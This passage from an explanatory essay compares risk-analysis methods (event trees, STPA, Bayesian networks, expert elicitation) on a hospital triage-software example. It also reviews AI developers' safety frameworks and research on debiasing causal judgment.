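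An event tree runs the other way, starting from one event. The analyst lists the safeguards in the order they should act and splits the tree at each one by whether it works. Each path ends in an outcome with a probability. Of 1,000 deteriorating patients, the software misses 100, and nurses overrule 50 of those misses. For the other 50, the analyst needs to know how often the second check, by a colleague, is missing *after a nurse has failed*, which is 58% of the time. So 29 patients come to harm and a colleague catches the other 21.

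The layout makes it easier to notice that the ward's overall figure of 40% doesn't belong on that branch, though a careless analyst could still use it. The tree also shows that 71 of the 100 misses injure nobody. The hospital could start counting these near misses without waiting for injuries.

An event tree covers only what follows from its starting event. This one leaves out patients whom the software ranks correctly but nobody reaches in time. Touzet and colleagues note that engineers often combine the methods, using an event tree for the sequence and a fault tree to work out how each safeguard could fail. Neither diagram includes the number of injuries expected without the software, so we can't tell from the 29 injuries whether the ward would be safer without it.

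### Taking the ward through STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) assumes that people can come to harm even when every part of a system works as designed. Analysts therefore look for unsafe instructions and missing feedback between people and machines, as well as broken parts. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) sets out STPA's four stages, which work as follows on the ward.

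The analyst begins with the losses everyone wants to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them. Here the loss is an avoidable injury, and the dangerous condition is that a deteriorating patient goes too long without a review. (STPA's handbook calls this condition the "hazard", but the word has a different meaning here.) Reversing the condition gives a rule the ward must keep: every deteriorating patient gets a review in time.

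The next stage is to draw a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. The software prioritizes patients for the nurses, who decide whom to review. A ward manager decides how many nurses work each night and who does the second checks. The software and the nurses should receive patients' readings, and the manager should receive reports on the workload and missed patients.

The analyst then takes each instruction and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe.

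| The instruction | The manager assigns second checks | The software ranks a patient |
|---|---|---|
| is missing | Nobody has the job on a busy night | The patient has no ranking because nobody entered the readings |
| is there but does harm | The job goes to a nurse with too many patients already | A deteriorating patient ranks low |
| comes at the wrong time | A colleague gets the job after the patient has collapsed | The ranking arrives after the nurse has started her round |
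| lasts too long or stops too soon | Extra cover ends at midnight, while the ward is still full | An old ranking stays on the screen after the patient gets worse |

In the last stage, the analyst asks why each of these would happen. Mylius lists causes including software bugs, missing feedback, conflicting goals, staff without the authority to act, and false beliefs about what a person or program is controlling. The manager might leave too few people for second checks on a busy night because she planned the shifts two weeks earlier, nobody tells her during the night how many patients are getting worse, and she has a budget to keep. A nurse might accept a ranking that is too low because, on those same nights, she has too many patients to look at everyone's readings herself. Both problems stem from staffing that doesn't respond to the workload.

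That is the link between busy nights and the two human failures. A simple chain of miss, nurse and second check leaves out this link because the manager does nothing between the miss and the injury. The STPA diagram shows her directing both safeguards, so an analyst who goes through her instructions has a good chance of finding it. The analyst might then give the manager a live count of deteriorating patients and permission to call in more staff, whereas someone using the chain might retrain the nurses.

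STPA also helps with delayed effects. For example, if a colleague catches the software's misses and nobody tells the nurse, the software looks more reliable to her than it is, and she will probably check it less.

But STPA gives no probabilities, so the hospital can't use it to learn that the rate of harm is 2.9% and not 2%, or to decide which of the eight problems in the table to deal with first. The result also depends on how much the analyst includes in the diagram. An analyst who leaves out the manager will miss the busy nights, just as they would with a simple chain.

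### Bayesian networks

A *Bayesian network* adds numbers to a diagram of this sort. The analyst draws arrows from causes to effects and, for every item, enters its probability under each combination of its direct causes. A computer can then work out the probability of any item given what is known about the others. For the ward, arrows run from "busy night" to the nurse's failure and to the missing check, and from those two and the software's miss to the harm. Adding up busy and calm nights gives

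P(harm) = 0.1 × (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.029

This deals with the common cause that the fault tree ignored. If the arrows run from cause to effect, the analyst can also use the network to distinguish observing a cause from setting it. Suppose the hospital considers abolishing second checks to save money and looks up what happened to patients who didn't get one. Of those patients, 7.25% came to harm (0.029 ÷ 0.4). But 87.5% of them fell ill on busy nights, when nurses also failed more often, and abolishing the checks wouldn't change how many nights are busy. To predict its effect, the analyst deletes the arrow from "busy night" to the check, sets the check to "missing" and gets 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. The hospital's records, though accurate, would therefore overstate the harm from abolishing the checks.

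The arrows are assumptions, and Touzet and colleagues warn that they can be hard to validate. The tables also grow quickly. An effect with three yes-or-no causes needs 8 rows, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. A standard network can't contain a loop, so the analyst has to draw a separate copy of the ward for every month to represent the nurses' growing trust.

### Why a test score is not a risk estimate

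Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, argue that AI developers should build scenarios and estimates together. In their view, estimates made without a scenario tend to cover whatever is easy to measure, and they go wrong because only a scenario shows which steps depend on one another. Scenarios without estimates don't help anyone choose between two precautions.

They object in particular to treating a model's capability score as a measure of its risk. A score is one input to a risk model, which should output a likelihood and an amount of harm. The ranking software's 10% miss rate, for example, is only one of the numbers needed to calculate the risk on the ward.

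The paper also distinguishes risk models from safety cases, the structured arguments that DeepMind used for Gemini 2.5 Pro. People writing a safety case look for enough evidence to support the claim that a system is safe, while those building a risk model look for ways it could do harm. A risk model's results can be used as evidence in a safety case, but Touzet and colleagues think a convincing safety case can distract people from routes to harm that nobody examined.

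SaferAI's paper proposes that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with a limit on risk set in advance. It notes that nuclear power and aviation became much safer after making such modelling routine. The modelling may have helped, but nobody can observe the same industries without it. Their experience also may not carry over to AI, because their engineers can calculate how most parts will behave and have decades of accident records. Banks had elaborate risk models before the financial crisis of 2008, and these did not prevent it. SaferAI develops and promotes risk modelling for AI, so the paper is better read as an informed case for the method than as an independent evaluation of it.

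### From a benchmark to a sum of money

Published AI risk models seldom cover the whole route from hazard to harm. Touzet and colleagues describe a model by their co-author Malcolm Murray and others (2025) that fills in a single, usually missing step. The model converts a language model's score on a benchmark of hacking tasks into the probability that attackers complete one step of a cyberattack.

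The researchers show cybersecurity experts increasingly difficult tasks that a language model can solve. At each level of difficulty, they ask how likely attackers would be to complete the step if they had a model that capable. Under the IDEA protocol, the experts answer alone, discuss their reasons and revise their answers privately, and the researchers then average the revised answers. The averages link each level of performance on the benchmark to an estimated probability that attackers would complete the step.

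That probability still has to go into a larger model. A simple one, with invented numbers, would be

yearly loss = attempts × P(step succeeds) × P(attack succeeds | step succeeds) × average loss

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, a tenth of those that get past the step succeed, and a successful attack costs $1 million. If attackers complete the step 20% of the time without the AI model and 30% of the time with it, the yearly loss rises from $20 million to $30 million, so the marginal risk is $10 million a year.

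The number of attempts and the average loss would come from records of past attacks, and the 30% from the experts' reading of the benchmark. The 20% is the baseline, and Touzet and colleagues note that good data on baselines is often missing too. If the experts consider anything from 15% to 60% plausible with the model, the marginal risk could be anywhere from −$5 million to $40 million.

Analysts use *Monte Carlo simulation* to combine such ranges in a model with many uncertain numbers. A computer draws one value from each range, calculates the loss, and repeats this thousands of times to show how often each result occurs.

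The example also shows why the benchmark score can't be used as a measure of the risk. If the AI makes attacks so cheap that attempts double, the yearly loss is $60 million and the marginal risk is $40 million, even though the score is the same.

Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), whose approach the paper also covers, multiply three probabilities: that a capability exists, that somebody misuses it if it does, and that harm follows if they do. They then place the scenario in a broad band of likelihood and on one of six levels of severity. Broad bands are less likely than exact figures to give a false impression of precision. The formula suits deliberate misuse but would need different steps for the hospital, where the harm doesn't involve misuse.

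### What happens when people try these methods on AI

There is little evidence about how well the methods work on AI systems. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 people whose work at six companies involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewers introduced STPA and *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), and asked how each method might apply to a system the participant had assessed before.

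In FMEA, analysts list everything a system has to do and how each function could fail. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first. (Rismani and colleagues say a detection score of 10 means *easy* to detect, which would give the most obvious failures priority. Engineers normally use 10 for the failures that are hardest to detect.) Because analysts consider one failure at a time, they can easily miss joint causes. Multiplying the scores also hides differences between failures. A severe, rare and well-hidden failure (9 × 3 × 8) gets 216, the same as one that scores 6 on everything.

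Rismani and colleagues concluded that both methods could give useful structure to work that is often improvised, but they expected the methods to run into trouble in companies that reward teams for launching products. Participants said that mitigating a risk can delay a launch, and that the people who find a risk often have no power to act on it.

These were first impressions from people who weren't safety engineers, and only two of the 30 participants were engineers who build the systems. They heard an introduction of about five minutes to each method and then discussed it for about ten. Nobody analysed a system in full, so the study shows that people in these jobs found the methods promising, but not that the methods find more routes to harm. In an earlier, less encouraging study with eight participants, Martelaro and colleagues concluded that existing hazard analysis tools can't readily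 support machine learning.

Mylius applied STPA to a scenario for which other researchers had already sketched a safety case, and found technical, human and organizational causes that the sketch hadn't spelled out. But those researchers never meant the sketch to be complete, so this compares a systematic analysis with an outline. Mylius himself says that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. A fairer test would give two teams the same system and the same number of hours, have only one of them use STPA, and count the known faults each team found.

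He also answers the objection that STPA takes too much work. In a pilot at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and fixing these would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot is the most practical evidence of the three, although it concerned the reliability of Google's services, not AI. The claim about prevention is also a judgment made after the incidents, when the warning signs are easiest to see.

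### What the EU asks for and what developers publish

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks, and a company can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice of July 2025. Signatories must do risk modelling. Chin (2025) reports in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that the Code defines this as a structured process for specifying how a systemic risk from a model might come about. That definition matches the scenario half of what Touzet and colleagues mean by risk modelling, but doesn't mention probabilities.

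The Code avoids the more common term "threat modelling" because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Chin adds the better reason that a threat implies an attacker, and some AI risks have none. He recommends STPA for risks with feedback loops or many interacting parts. The Code lists four systemic risks (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation), none of which covers software that ranks patients on a ward.

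*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses what twelve developers promise in their published safety policies. These promises have some legal weight, since California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. The researchers scored each document on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. The total for risk modelling combines three parts, weighted 40%, 40% and 20%. These are the scores for five of the twelve developers.

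| Developer | Risk modelling in total | Publishing risk models (40%) | Method (40%) | Outside validation (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 41% | 50% | 39% | 25% |
| xAI | 31% | 50% | 2% | 50% |
| Anthropic | 29% | 25% | 21% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 18% | 25% | 9% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 13% | 25% | 9% | 0% |

The other seven scored between 4% and 15%. xAI came second because it published a scenario in concrete steps, although it said almost nothing about how it builds such scenarios. No developer published a probability or a severity for any of its risk models, so none of the documents contains a complete risk model as SaferAI defines one. Scores were even lower, at most 10%, for having a process to discover kinds of risk that aren't yet on the list.

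SaferAI's researchers did the scoring, using criteria they adapted from a framework that SaferAI staff had helped to write. Three of the evaluation's authors also worked on the paper by Touzet and colleagues. SaferAI had also helped to write one of the policies being scored, from the Emirati company G42, which came third overall but scored only 15% for risk modelling. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them. The scores are best understood as measuring how closely each document follows SaferAI's recommendations.

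The scores are also a poor measure of what happens inside the companies. A developer would score badly if it kept good models private, and well if it made promises and ignored them. Another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while Stelling and colleagues gave them 20% and 21% overall. The ratings differ partly because AI Lab Watch counts more than the published policy. Stelling and colleagues' evaluation doesn't cover the policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026.

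### Numbers that look firmer than they are

When experts supply most of the numbers, a risk model can make guesses look like measurements. Touzet and colleagues warn that people give figures too much weight, especially precise ones. Experts' guesses can also be far off. Those who forecast the laboratory trial with novices expected about five times as many successes with AI as there were.

Errors of this size grow when analysts multiply estimates. For example, a model might multiply three expert estimates, each of which could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is likely to be within a factor of about 7 of the truth. If the experts all err in the same direction, perhaps because they have read the same alarming or reassuring reports, the product could be off by a factor of 27. A Monte Carlo simulation that treats the errors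 as independent will give the narrower range in both cases, and analysts can't detect the mistake from its output.

Defenders can reply that a decision to launch contains a guess about risk even if nobody writes it down. A written guess at least lets a critic point to the step she disagrees with, as Soares did with Carlsmith's. This is a good argument for publishing the steps and the ranges, but a weak one for letting a regulator approve a system because its estimate is just below a limit. Touzet and colleagues report that all five industries they surveyed combine estimates with requirements that apply whatever the estimate. A hospital could similarly refuse to run the software on any night when nobody is free to do second checks.

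### Events that nobody has imagined

Better estimates can't help with an event that the model leaves out. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider such omissions the main obstacle to estimating catastrophic risks from AI. They sort possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts can't give a probability to a catastrophe nobody has imagined, because they don't know there is anything to estimate.

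They propose making it a regular job to imagine such events. One team writes detailed scenarios of catastrophes. A separate team of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each is and what it would cost, and decision-makers receive a summary. The teams then repeat the exercise to imagine events they had missed.

The simplest version of their mathematics comes from insurance. The total loss up to time t is

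X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of events so far and each Z is the loss from one event. If the number of events and their size are independent, the expected yearly loss is the number of events per year times the average loss. Suppose a company has two outages a year that cost $3 million each, which makes $6 million. Somebody then imagines a failure that might happen once in 200 years and cost $2 billion. It adds another $10 million a year, more than all the outages together, and a company that relied on its own records would have counted it as zero.

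The American government already does something similar. Under its terrorism insurance programme, it describes a hypothetical attack on a particular street corner and has insurers estimate their losses. However, the example that Carpenter and colleagues quote does not require insurers to estimate how likely the attack is, so it is a precedent for only the easier half of the underwriters' job.

They argue that, under reasonable assumptions, their process gives better estimates than relying on past events alone. The process can also calm exaggerated fears, since writing out every step of a catastrophe may show that one step is very unlikely. But relying on past events alone is a weak baseline, because it gives zero probability to anything that has never happened. According to Mylius, some AI developers' safety policies mention workshops and exercises with experts, and comparing the process with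 those would be more useful.

The proposal also calls for "thick" scenarios, full of causes and details. These should help people find precautions, but they also encourage the conjunction fallacy, as the invasion scenario did in Istanbul. Keeping the two teams apart prevents writers from assessing their own scenarios, but the underwriters still have to read them. Ideally, the underwriters would first estimate how likely the final loss is by any route.

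### Keeping the map up to date

Even a good map of the routes to harm is of little use if a company draws it the week before launch. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety assurance researchers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make this criticism of safety cases for advanced AI. They object that these documents mostly argue that a finished system is safe because tests found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they pass flight tests. Their field uses the term "paper safety" for a safety case written only to confirm a decision to launch.

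They want developers to look for hazards from the first design until the system goes out of use. The hospital would then draw the STPA diagram before buying the software, when it could still ask the supplier for a screen that shows each ranking's age. It would also update the Bayesian network, which is built with the failure rates that the software and the nurses had at launch. Both rates rise over the following year, and unless somebody enters the new ones, the network will still give 2.9% as the rate of harm when the true rate has risen to 4.3%.

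## Whether people can be taught to reason better about causes

A Bayesian network or an STPA diagram contains only what its author thought to include, so the author's reasoning still matters. Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested exercises and courses meant to improve causal reasoning, and several work, at least for a while. But most of the experiments used students, and they targeted errors that only partly overlap with the ones people make about AI deployments.

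### Explaining a second outcome

Telling people to be fair doesn't seem to help much. In *Considering the Opposite*, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Participants who were asked to be as objective as a judge still found the study on their own side more convincing and ended up with more extreme views, as did participants who got no such instruction. The bias disappeared among those who had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if its results had favoured the other side.

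Explaining how something could happen makes people think it more likely, even when they know the event is hypothetical, and safety teams write such explanations as part of their job. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, tested whether explaining a second outcome undoes the effect. In their study, 307 psychology students read about a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter. Each firefighter had given two risky and two cautious answers on a test, so the records showed no relationship between risk-taking and job performance. The students then explained why a particular relationship might exist and estimated the actual correlation.

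| What the students explained | Average estimated correlation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.32 |
| Why risk-takers make better firefighters | 0.65 |
| Why risk-taking makes no difference | 0.29 |
| Why risk-takers make worse firefighters | −0.17 |
| Any two of these relationships | 0.26 to 0.33 |

A second explanation removed the whole effect of the first, even when the two weren't opposites. Students who explained a negative relationship and then no relationship gave about the same estimate as those who explained a negative relationship and then a positive one, so they weren't just averaging the two relationships they had explained.

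However, the second explanation only returned the students to 0.32, which is what they would have said without any exercise. The right answer was 0. The exercise removed the distortion that came from explaining one outcome, but not the belief about firefighters that students already held. A safety team that has spent a week on one disaster scenario should probably explain another outcome before estimating anything. If the whole team already believes that nurses catch most mistakes, the exercise may not change that belief.

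In a second study, 548 students predicted a football match. Those who explained a convincing win by one team favoured that team, but less so if they also had to explain a close win by the same team. The facts they remembered favoured it about as strongly either way. Hirt and Markman infer that the second explanation works by getting people to imagine further outcomes, not by balancing their memory. In their third study, the effect also depended on how plausible people found the alternative, so an alternative that nobody believes is unlikely to help. The students made their judgments in the same session, so these results don't show that the benefit lasts.

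Asking people for more alternatives can make their judgment worse. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, had students list either 3 or 12 thoughts about success or failure, before a real exam or just after they learned their grades. The students' judgments depended on how easily the thoughts came as well as on what the thoughts were. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, found that people who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently showed more hindsight bias than people who listed two. Apparently they took the difficulty of finding ten as a sign that the event had been inevitable. A form with 12 blank lines for "other possible causes" could have the same effect on an investigator.

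Some evidence comes from professionals too. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988), Hal Arkes and colleagues gave neuropsychologists a case with several possible diagnoses and told some of them which one was correct. Hindsight bias was less common among those who first had to write down one reason for each diagnosis. An engineer reviewing an incident could write down one reason for each possible cause in a few minutes.

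### Imagining that the failure has already happened

In a *premortem*, a team about to start a project assumes that the project has already failed, and each member writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the method in 2007, claiming that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes.

The study he cited, *Back to the Future* by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington (1989), found only that people gave about 30% *more* reasons. As Collins points out in *The premortem*, it did not assess how good the reasons were. The study also helps to explain why the method works. The researchers varied separately whether an event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain or only possible, and certainty made the difference. A hospital board therefore needs to ask "A patient has died after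 a miss; why?" instead of "Could a patient die?", but it doesn't need to picture itself a year from now.

People think of alternative causes more readily when they diagnose, starting from the effect, than when they predict, starting from the cause. In Brown University's account of this research, Adam Darlow says that alternatives come to mind when people have to judge how likely it is that a named cause was responsible, and that just naming the cause isn't enough.

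Later experiments measured more than the number of reasons people gave. Collins describes one by Veinott and colleagues (2010), in which 178 university students assessed a plan for a flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. That is an improvement only if the students were overconfident to begin with, which the experiment couldn't show.

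In a better test, Gallop and Bischoff (2016) put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers in teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks of adding a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The scenario came from a real project, so the researchers knew which unexpected problems had occurred. Some teams used a premortem and others brainstormed. A panel that did not know which method each team had used judged that the premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. The premortem teams were also better at finding the problems that the real project had missed. Engineers are more like AI developers than students are, but there were only about 20 teams, and all of them worked on the same torpedo.

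A premortem can also introduce a bias. Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, found that it reduced overconfidence, but that people blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, than on their own skill or effort. At the hospital, managers might list a flu epidemic and a fault in the supplier's software but leave out their own shift planning. An obvious remedy would be to ask each person for at least one cause within their control, but I know of no test of this.

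### Games and videos about bias

Exercises like these help with the problem at hand, but a course is worth more if people still reason better months later, about problems not labelled as tests. *Debiasing Decisions*, by Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015), tested for lasting effects. Volunteers either played a computer game with practice and personal feedback or watched a training video. One experiment covered confirmation bias (seeking or favouring evidence for what one already believes), explaining people's behaviour by their character instead of their situation, and believing that one is less biased than others. The other covered relying on the first number one hears, judging probability by resemblance, and assuming that others think as one does.

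The games reduced measured bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced it by about 19% both times. These are good results for a single session, though the tests covered the same biases as the training.

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019), by Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge, reports a test of whether the training carried over to a decision outside the games. The researchers had 290 graduate students in professional programmes play one of the games. Depending on their timetable, the students played it before or after working on a business case, and nobody told them the two were connected. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, where the engineers had data that pointed to a cause of failure but didn't look at all of it. Students who played the game before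 the case were 29% less likely than those who played it afterwards to choose the inferior option that confirmed the initial hypothesis.

This is probably the best evidence that training can improve a decision about causes in a new setting, but it concerns just one error. A student who learns to look for evidence against the cause she favours may still assume that there is only one cause.

### Drawing the causes, alone and in teams

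Someone who discovers one possible cause of an event should usually lower their estimate of the alternatives, but not to zero. In the earlier coding agent example, the agent's faulty code had a 30% chance of causing an outage, and another cause had an independent 40% chance. Once an outage has happened, the chance that the other cause was at work is 0.4/0.58, or 69%. If engineers then confirm that the faulty code was enough by itself, the chance falls back to 40%. *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) reports that people do lower their estimates in such cases, but by less than the causal structure implies. The researchers suggest that some people may assume the causes strengthen each other, in which case a smaller reduction would be right.

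If that is correct, people who seem to make a mistake may just have a different diagram in mind, and drawing it would reveal this. Several of the same researchers tested a drawing tool in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (2020). Lay people who learned to build Bayesian networks with simplified software solved complicated probability problems better than people who had received general training in probability. The difference was large, at about 0.8 standard deviations.

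Teams with the same software did even better. In *Individuals vs. BARD* (2020), Kevin Korb and colleagues had 25 teams draw networks, comment on one another's work anonymously and write a joint report. Another 58 people worked alone with ordinary office software. The teams scored 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations higher than the individuals on three problems spread over five weeks.

The comparison changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the diagrams rather than from working in a team. Teamwork can help a lot by itself. When Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin (2010) repeated the problem about Linda the bank teller in *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, 45% of people answering alone made the error, compared with 34% of pairs and 17% of groups of three. Small payments for a correct answer also reduced the error rate among people answering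 alone, from 58% to 33%. But anyone who sees the answer to the Linda problem can prove it to the others, and few disputes about the risks of AI are settled by that kind of proof.

The experiments with networks have a similar limit. They used problems written to have a correct answer that a network could calculate. The results therefore show that diagrams help people work out the consequences of causes they have been told about, but not that drawing a diagram helps anyone notice a cause missing from it, which was the difficulty with the mechanics' fault tree.

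### A matrix for competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies teach a method called *analysis of competing hypotheses*. The analyst lists every explanation she can think of, checks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation, and favours the one with the least evidence against it. This seems like a good way to avoid settling on the first plausible cause.

*The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, by Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019), reports a test of the method on 50 intelligence analysts. Half were trained in the method and used it on a problem with a known statistical answer, while the others worked on the problem as they liked. The trained analysts didn't follow all the steps. The evidence that the method reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate.

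Simple arithmetic helped more, and it required no training. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they summed to 100%, then averaged the analysts' answers. Together, these steps cut the average error by 61%.

Both the matrix and the adjustment assume that only one of the explanations is true. This suits a question such as which of four groups carried out an attack, but not the hospital case, where the harm required all three failures. An analyst who entered these failures as competing explanations would have to reject two real causes, and forcing their contributions to sum to 100% would repeat the mistake about shares of blame. The method can still help choose between complete accounts of an incident, each including all the joint causes, but Dhami and colleagues didn't test it on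 such accounts.

Elected officials may be harder to help than analysts. Julian Christensen and Donald Moynihan found in *Motivated Reasoning and Policy Information* that politicians resist debiasing more than the public does. When politicians had to justify how they read a set of figures, they relied more on their political attitudes and less on the figures, so they made more mistakes, perhaps because they are practised at defending positions. A parliamentary committee that asks ministers to explain their reasoning on AI risk may learn a lot about their views, but having to explain may not improve the ministers' judgment.

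### Remedies proposed for AI

In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, Roy-Stang and Davies (2025) review about 20 biases that could distort judgments of AI risk. They predict how these biases affect AI developers and policymakers, and suggest tests for many of the predictions, but report no experiment. Their evidence for the remedies comes from studies of other subjects.

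| Bias | What researchers have tested elsewhere | Proposed for AI, but untested |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | Showing people their own earlier reasoning reduced the bias in a laboratory | Keeping a record of forecasts and consulting it after an incident |
| Anchoring on a first number | Listing reasons why the number is irrelevant reduced it | Forecasts of when AI will match people |
| Judging by a typical example | Defining the bias and giving an example helped operations managers | Assessments that treat one chatbot as typical of all AI |
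| Overconfidence | Feedback on past errors helped, but people remained far too confident | Courses for people who work on AI |

The review also lists failures. Knowing about anchors doesn't protect people from them, and warning people about following the crowd didn't stop them from doing it in financial decisions. As in the death penalty studies, telling people about a bias seems less reliable than giving them something specific to do, although the operations managers are an exception.

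Roy-Stang and Davies found no tested remedy for *restraint bias*, the tendency to overestimate one's own self-control. They predict that people who use AI will overestimate how carefully they will check its output. The nurses in the hospital example may well sincerely promise to review every ranking. Until there is a way to correct this bias, the hospital would do better to measure how often the nurses catch planted mistakes than to rely on their promises.

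Another approach is to leave less to judgment. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, break a system's risk down into 64 observable factors, such as how many people use it and whether anyone has tested it for bias. Likelihood and impact each start at 1 on a scale of 1 to 5, and as a rule of thumb each relevant factor adds a point. The assessor then calculates

risk = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness / 5)

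Checking facts is easier than guessing a probability, but an assessor who rates the controls 5 out of 5 gets a risk of zero, however dangerous the system is. Dividing one factor into two raises the score, much as splitting a branch of the fault tree raised people's estimates. Adding points also can't represent failures that cause harm only in combination. Murphy and Matthews acknowledge that interactions need more work and that nobody has yet validated the framework in practice.

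### Tools that suggest harms

Language models can now list possible harms in seconds. This could help with the main problem Russo and Kolzow found with fault trees, which was that people don't think of the missing causes, but it may or may not improve their judgment.

After using Farsight, the tool for people who build prototypes, participants in a 2024 trial were better at identifying a prototype's harms without help. *RiskRAG* (2025), by Pooja Rao and colleagues, describes a tool that drafts a risk report for an AI model from the documentation of other models and about 600 real incidents. In a preliminary study, 50 developers preferred its reports to standard ones. In a larger study, 115 developers, designers and media professionals used the reports to choose a model for a particular purpose, and the researchers concluded that the participants chose more carefully.

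Choosing more carefully is closer to better judgment than listing more harms is. But neither trial followed a product after release to see which harms occurred, so neither could show whether participants worried about the right ones. A tool that suggests 40 harms might even distract a team from the 3 that matter.

The torpedo experiment offers a way to find out. Researchers could take deployments that later went wrong, describe them as they were beforehand, and ask teams with and without the tool to predict how they would go wrong. The incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt would suit this, because tests have already shown which hazards lead to harm in them. The researchers would have to use incidents that weren't in the training data of the tool's language model, or the model might reproduce the known outcome.

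### A procedure for one assessment

Suppose the hospital's managers have an afternoon to decide whether to buy the ranking software. They could follow the steps below, which draw on the results above. Steps marked "untested" lack direct evidence from those experiments. Each of the others has worked in at least one experiment, though not on an AI deployment, and nobody has tested the whole sequence.

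1. Everyone writes down a forecast and the reasons for it, and somebody files these for use after any accident. Lists of earlier reasoning reduced hindsight bias in the laboratory.
2. The group agrees on what would happen on the ward without the software, before discussing what the software would do. (Untested.)
3. Each person assumes that a patient has died after a miss and writes down why. Certainty produced more reasons, and premortems found better ones among engineers.
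4. Each person adds one cause that lies within their own control. This responds to Gandhi's finding. (Untested.)
5. Each person explains one or two other plausible outcomes, for example that the software works well but nurses lose skill. Hirt and Markman's students needed only one, and a demand for ten can backfire.
6. The group draws the causes and arrows, and compares drafts before settling on one. Teams that did this solved set problems much better than individuals with ordinary software.
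7. For each pair of causes, the group writes down whether the harm needs both or either is enough. (Untested.)
8. Somebody asks a language model for harms that the group has missed. Farsight's users got better at finding harms, but waiting until the group has made its own list is only a precaution against relying on the model's. (Untested.)
9. Everyone estimates the probability of harm separately, and somebody averages the answers. Averaging helped the intelligence analysts, after an adjustment that applies only when the possibilities exclude one another.
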